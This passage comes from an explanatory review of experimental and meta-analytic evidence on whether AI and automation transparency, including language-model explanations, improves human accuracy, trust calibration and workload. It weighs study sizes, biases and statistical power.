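The best recent evidence for language-model explanations comes from logic questions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten questions each from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied an answer to every question, and the researchers chose questions on which it was right 60% of the time. In the table, "errors corrected" means the person rejected a wrong answer and found the right one.

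| Display | Right answers accepted | Errors corrected | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People accepted more right answers and also corrected more errors, which a lower threshold for accepting answers cannot explain. Only the group shown the model's explanations was more accurate than the model itself, which was right 60% of the time. That group also gave the highest trust ratings, though the differences in trust were not significant. Its accuracy advantage over every other display was large and significant, but the exact size is uncertain because each group had 20 people and there were ten questions.

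The result fits poorly with a strict reading of Fok and Weld's theory. They classed the explanations in an earlier logical-reasoning experiment as not allowing verification, and Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that experiment. The model's explanations may have been easier to check. A reader can compare each step of a verbal argument with the question, and an argument for a wrong answer may have to include a visibly bad step.

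The result was different for visual puzzles, where people's confidence rose after they saw an explanation but their accuracy did not. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve pattern puzzles in stages. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw an explanation, in words or as a heatmap. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

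In a second puzzle experiment, people given verbal explanations corrected 16% of the AI's errors, while people given probabilities corrected 38%, although the differences between displays narrowly missed significance (p = .055). A visual pattern may be harder to check from a description than by looking at it. Probabilities did not help on the logic questions, so neither display was best for both tasks.

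The case for explanations also gets stronger as models become more reliable. If people kept accepting Theta's answers at the rates in the experiment, explanations alone would produce more right decisions than sources alone once Theta was right more than about 75% of the time. If Theta were right 90% of the time, about 72% of decisions would be right with explanations alone and about 69% with sources alone. Accepting every answer would raise that to 90%, so explanations would help mainly by stopping people from rejecting good answers. They would still make the rare errors harder to catch, which matters most where a single error could do serious harm.

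Developers can also train a model to write explanations that improve people's judgement. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried this on a task where people judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The researchers collected people's decisions and trained a simulator on them to reproduce how people respond to explanations. They then used the simulator to train the model that writes the explanations.

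People who saw only the text were right 50.2% of the time, no better than chance. With the trained explanations, they were right 63.8% of the time. Five other kinds of explanation helped with human-written texts, but none raised accuracy above 50% on AI-written ones. With the trained explanations, accuracy was 60.8% on AI-written texts and 66.7% on human-written ones, so these explanations did more than make people favour one answer.

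The study also tested a language model in place of the human participants. With the untrained explanations, it identified the texts correctly 76.4% of the time, while people did little better than chance. The researchers suspect that the model could already recognise AI-written text. A developer who tested explanations only on other models could therefore approve ones that barely help people.

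## How strong is the evidence when all the studies are pooled?

Single experiments on transparency disagree so often that a reader could support almost any view by picking the right ones. Systematic reviews guard against this by collecting every study that meets set criteria. A *meta-analysis* also averages the results, giving more precise studies more weight. Most of the averages below are standardised differences, written *d* or *g*, which divide the difference between two conditions' average scores by the spread of scores between people. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

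### Reviews of vehicle, aviation and control-room experiments

Bhaskara's 2017 review was an early warning that the fullest display was not always the best. It covered five studies, all co-authored by Chen, the lead author of the SAT model, so they were far from independent. In one study, people planned routes for a team of soldiers and a robot with limited fuel. They used the most fuel when the screen gave only basic route information and less when it added the agent's reasons, but fuel use rose again when it also added forecasts. Battery use did not differ between the displays.

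The findings conflicted on trust, as the infantry and convoy experiments illustrate, and on usability. Participants found the dispatch interface more usable when the agent gave its reasons, but found the convoy interface less usable. Bhaskara concluded that nobody could yet say how much information to show, or what kind.

Five years later, van de Merwe and colleagues searched more widely. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17, with samples of 10 to 176 people. Of these studies, 53% used military tasks. The results depended on what the person had to do.

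| Task | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the agent's proposals | 6 | Measured in one study, with mixed results | No change found | Better decisions in three studies, no effect in one; response times varied |
| Supervise the agent and step in | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower; higher in one study | Mostly better; worse in one nuclear experiment |
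| Only monitor the agent | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | Measured in one study, with no effect |

The nuclear experiments are especially useful because licensed control-room operators took part. When the displays showed the automation's activity next to each component, operators reported a lower workload and responded faster to faults. In a later experiment, one agent ran the whole plant and separate screens showed its activities. Operators with those screens detected fewer deviations than operators without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the extra screens drew attention away from the plant.

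The review describes a pattern but not its size, because many of the original papers reported too few statistics to calculate an average effect. The reviewers instead compared which results were significant. This method can mislead because small studies often miss a real effect and then look like evidence against it. The reviewers also left out studies that measured only trust or usability. Their "promising" conclusion about transparency therefore applies to situation awareness and performance, and cannot support the claim that transparency raises trust.

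### Average effects on performance

Two meta-analyses of automation research reached very different conclusions. Rajabiyazdi's *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (2023) found 46 eligible experiments, of which 30 measured task performance. She grouped the experiments by how many types of information the fuller display added, to avoid mixing unlike displays. Her *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* reports that one such group of ten studies does not show that transparency improves performance on average. Her dissertation found "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle". She had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or looked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results.

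Sargent, Walters and Wickens reviewed 81 studies in 2023 and found large benefits from transparency. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports their averages, including separate figures for routine operation and for when the automation failed.

| Outcome | All conditions | Routine operation | Automation failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
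| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Errors (negative means fewer) | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

The last column is worrying because transparency was linked to larger rises in trust and dependence when the automation failed than in routine operation, but to a much smaller fall in errors. This contrast shows why an average over all conditions is a poor guide to emergencies. It doesn't prove that transparency makes people depend on failing automation, because the figures in each column may come from different experiments.

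Effects this large can also result partly from how they are calculated. In a within-subjects experiment, an analyst may divide the average change by the spread of people's changes instead of the spread of their scores. If people's scores on two displays correlate at 0.8, dividing this way makes the effect appear about 1.6 times as large.

The most informative average for explanations of AI predictions comes from Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI stands for explainable AI). Haag combined 33 studies that compared separate groups of people. In each study, people chose between categories, and the researchers could score each choice as right or wrong.

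| Comparison | Average effect on accuracy (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with an explanation, against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with an explanation, against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – feature importance | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
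| – counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Most of the benefit came from the advice rather than the explanation. If participants' accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an explanation that adds 0.09 standard deviations raises accuracy by about 1.4 points. At the upper end of the interval, the gain is 2.4 points.

The true gain may be smaller still. Studies with weaknesses such as unclear random assignment or many excluded participants reported larger effects. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07, with an interval that just includes zero. The three styles of explanation did not differ reliably, so the average is not small simply because it combines one good style with two useless ones. Haag found no sign of publication bias.

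Reviewers can easily confuse the effect of explanations with the effect of AI advice. Short cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues as evidence that explanations improve users' performance. But as Haag points out, the meta-analysis found that adding explanations to AI advice produced a small gain that was not significant.

Haag excluded experiments in which the same people used several kinds of support, because what they learn with one can affect how they perform with the next. That rule excludes the first American dispatch experiments and both landing-planner experiments. The pooled average therefore describes research like the online loan studies much better than it describes dispatch, where the gains in accuracy were many times larger.

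*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a broader meta-analysis, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments to test whether people and AI do better together than apart. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and explanations made no significant difference. Designers should therefore not assume that adding an explanation to a highly accurate model will let people improve on it.

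### Does the correlation with trust show that transparency causes trust?

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218). Elsewhere the paper gives 0.194, with a slightly different interval. The correlation is weak on the paper's own scale, although the abstract calls it moderate. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust.

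The narrow interval is for the average correlation, but individual studies varied widely. Based on a rough calculation from the variation Atf and Lewis report, the correlation in a new study could fall anywhere between about zero and 0.4.

The pooled correlation cannot show that explainability increases trust, although Atf and Lewis conclude that it "does indeed bolster trust". In many surveys, people rate both how clear a system is and how much they trust it. Those who already trust the system may rate it as clearer because they trust it. A person's general attitude to technology may also raise both ratings. If that attitude has a correlation of 0.45 with each rating, the two ratings will have a correlation of about 0.20 (0.45 × 0.45) even if neither affects the other, which would be enough to produce the entire pooled correlation.

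Perceived transparency also differs from the amount of information on the screen. In the 2014 landing-planner experiment, pilots did not rate the fuller displays as significantly more transparent. A designer who changes the display does not directly control how transparent it seems.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) contains both experimental and correlational evidence. Participants saw charts explaining an AI's decision, with or without text written by a language model. The text raised their trust by 0.255 points on the questionnaire's scale. The experimenters controlled who saw the text, so this figure estimates its effect. People whose sense of understanding rose by one point also tended to report 0.682 points more trust. The researchers conclude that understanding accounts for 0.239 of the 0.255 points, nearly all of the text's effect on trust.

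That may be right, but the researchers did not control whether participants felt they understood the AI, so something else, such as enjoying the text, could have raised both ratings. The questionnaire also measured only whether people thought they understood the AI, and the language-model experiments show that confidence can far exceed accuracy.

Transparency may both raise and lower trust. In *Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Transparency and Employees’ Trust*, perceived transparency was linked to higher trust because employees saw the AI as more effective, and to lower trust because it made them more uncomfortable. The overall relationship could be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on which influence is stronger. *Employees’ Appraisals and Trust of Artificial Intelligences’ Transparency and Opacity* cites earlier studies in which trust rose with transparency, did not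 change, or rose and then fell.

Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, argue that designers should aim for vigilance instead of maximum trust. They place vigilance midway between extreme distrust ("opposition") and extreme complacency ("loafing"). They think transparency may be crucial for achieving vigilance, but that explanations may be a poor way to provide it. Telling users how confident the AI is and how well it has performed might help more, as might shifting tasks between person and machine as conditions change.

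Zerilli and colleagues wrote a narrative review, so it offers no average effect to support this ranking. The experiments on confidence displays described earlier also had mixed results. Zerilli and colleagues expect that overcoming distrust will matter more in the long run than curbing excessive trust. That is plausible if AI systems become more reliable than their users, but complacency will still be the greater danger wherever a rare error would have severe consequences.

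### What can 12 pilots show?

Both landing-planner experiments had 12 pilots. In a within-subjects comparison of two displays, with the usual 5% threshold, 12 pilots give an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.89 standard deviations of the pilots' individual changes. That equals about 0.89 standard deviations of the scores themselves if pilots' scores on the two displays correlate at 0.5, and about 0.56 if they correlate at 0.8. Researchers with few experts available prefer this design because it can detect smaller effects when scores are strongly correlated.

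If the true effect were half a standard deviation of those changes, a study of 12 pilots would detect it only about 35% of the time. A non-significant result from such a study is therefore weak evidence that a display has no effect. With 12 pilots, a difference also has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant, so every study that detected the effect would overstate it. Readers who see only the significant results will expect too much from the display.

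Detecting small effects requires more people than a pilot study could recruit. To have an 80% chance of detecting Haag's average effect of 0.09, researchers would need about 970 people if each person used both displays and their scores on the two correlated at 0.5, or about 3,900 people in total if each person used only one display.

Most experiments also test many outcomes. In a 2026 experiment by the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, for example, 24 aviators worked with transparent and opaque displays and with voluntary and forced handoffs to automation. The researchers recorded workload ratings, performance, heart signals, pupil size, eye movements, situation awareness and trust. If none of the effects being tested exist, ten independent tests at the 5% threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result, and 20 tests have a 64% chance.

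Each outcome in such a design allows three tests, one each for the display, the handoff and their combination. Ten outcomes would mean 30 tests and, if the tests were independent, a 79% chance of at least one false positive. Outcomes from the same person are related, so the real risk is probably lower, but it is still far above 5%.

The usual remedy for testing many outcomes is to choose one main outcome in advance or to require stronger evidence from each test. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The trust results in the landing-planner experiments have *p* values of about .017 and .025, calculated from the published F statistics. The first would remain significant after a correction for two tests but not for three, and both experiments measured more than three outcomes. The effect on correct decisions in the 53-student dispatch experiment (*p* of about .00008)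 would remain significant even after a correction for 500 tests.

### Is it the reasoning or the extra facts?

A fuller display often gives the operator new facts as well as the agent's reasoning. If the agent recommends a detour "because of dense fog", the operator learns both why the agent chose the route and that there is fog. A separate weather report might have helped just as much. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would show both groups the fog report and tell only one that the agent had based its choice on it.

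Few studies do this. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* comes closest, because it tested the same charts with and without a recommendation, but it did not establish whether the charts' benefit depended on the recommendation.

Rajabiyazdi also tested explanations directly, with 24 chemical engineering students who judged whether parts of a hydraulic system needed replacing. A model gave its prediction with a chart of the most important measurements, a set of decision rules, or both. She found no evidence that showing the model's rationale improved performance, reliance, trust or workload, but the sample was small, so the study could have missed moderate effects.

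### Guessing what the researchers want

Participants who use several displays, each with more information than the last, can easily guess which one the researchers expect to do best. When a questionnaire then asks how much they trust each display, some will give the answer they think the researchers want. Others may dislike losing information, as some of the landing-planner pilots apparently did.

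Participants who want to please can't inflate their accuracy as easily, because they still have to find the right answer. They might work harder with the fullest display, but that is unlikely to explain gains as large as those in the first dispatch experiment.

Showing each person only one display removes most of the clues about what a study is testing. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, each student saw only one level of information, and trust was still higher with the fuller charts, so guessing the study's purpose cannot explain every rise in trust. But the experiment with 193 people, who also used only one display each, found no clear change in trust. The effect is therefore less dependable than the many within-subjects results suggest.

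### Errors written by the experimenter

Experimenters usually decide in advance when the agent will be wrong, because a reliable agent would make too few mistakes on its own. If an agent erred once in 200 missions, about 74% of participants in a 60-mission experiment would never see a mistake. Setting the agent to fail in 10% to 40% of cases gives researchers enough errors to study, but it also teaches participants to look for them. Operators who have seen hundreds of correct recommendations in a row may not check the agent's reasons at all.

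The experimenter also decides why the agent is wrong, and the dispatch experiments suggest that this largely determines whether transparency can help. Short varied the source of the errors across two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants. People decided whether to close a school because of snow, using a forecast that was right 70% or 90% of the time. Some also saw the raw data behind it. In one experiment, the forecasts failed because weather is hard to predict, so the data supported even the wrong forecasts. In the other, the algorithm had miscalculated, so participants who saw the data could spot the mistake.

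People trusted the forecasts highly whether or not they saw the data. More reliable forecasts increased trust, dependence and accuracy, but there was only a tendency for seeing the data to help more when the forecasts were less reliable. Weather forecasts are familiar, so people may have trusted them already, and trust in a new kind of agent might depend more on its display. Even so, the results suggest that an agent's reliability can matter more than anything the screen reveals about it.

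### Which findings survive?

The gain in accuracy from fuller dispatch displays holds up against most of these objections. American and Australian laboratories both found it using objectively scored decisions, and the statistical evidence was strong in several experiments. The Australian series includes comparisons between separate groups, so practice and guessing cannot explain all of the gain. The evidence is strongest that people accept more good advice. Whether they also reject more bad advice depends on the task, and the experiments cannot show how much of the gain comes from reasoning and how much from extra facts.

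The estimate that explaining AI predictions has a small average benefit is also fairly reliable, at least as an upper limit. Haag's figures come from 7,706 people in separate groups, and leaving out any single study barely changes them. A particular explanation could still help much more, as the trained explanations for spotting AI-written text did, but a designer would have to test it before expecting more than a percentage point or two of extra accuracy.

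The evidence that transparency can raise trust is weaker. Some randomised experiments found an increase without relying on the correlation between two ratings, but others found none. The pooled estimates also differ too much to give a reliable effect size. The evidence that transparency *calibrates* trust is weaker still, because most studies did not test whether trust rose for good recommendations and fell for bad ones.

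Most experiments found no rise in workload, but many were too small to rule one out. The strongest evidence against a rise comes from the 193-person experiment, where workload was lower with the fuller display, which did the arithmetic for the operator. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that workload rose in a robot-navigation study where the fuller display mainly added text to read.
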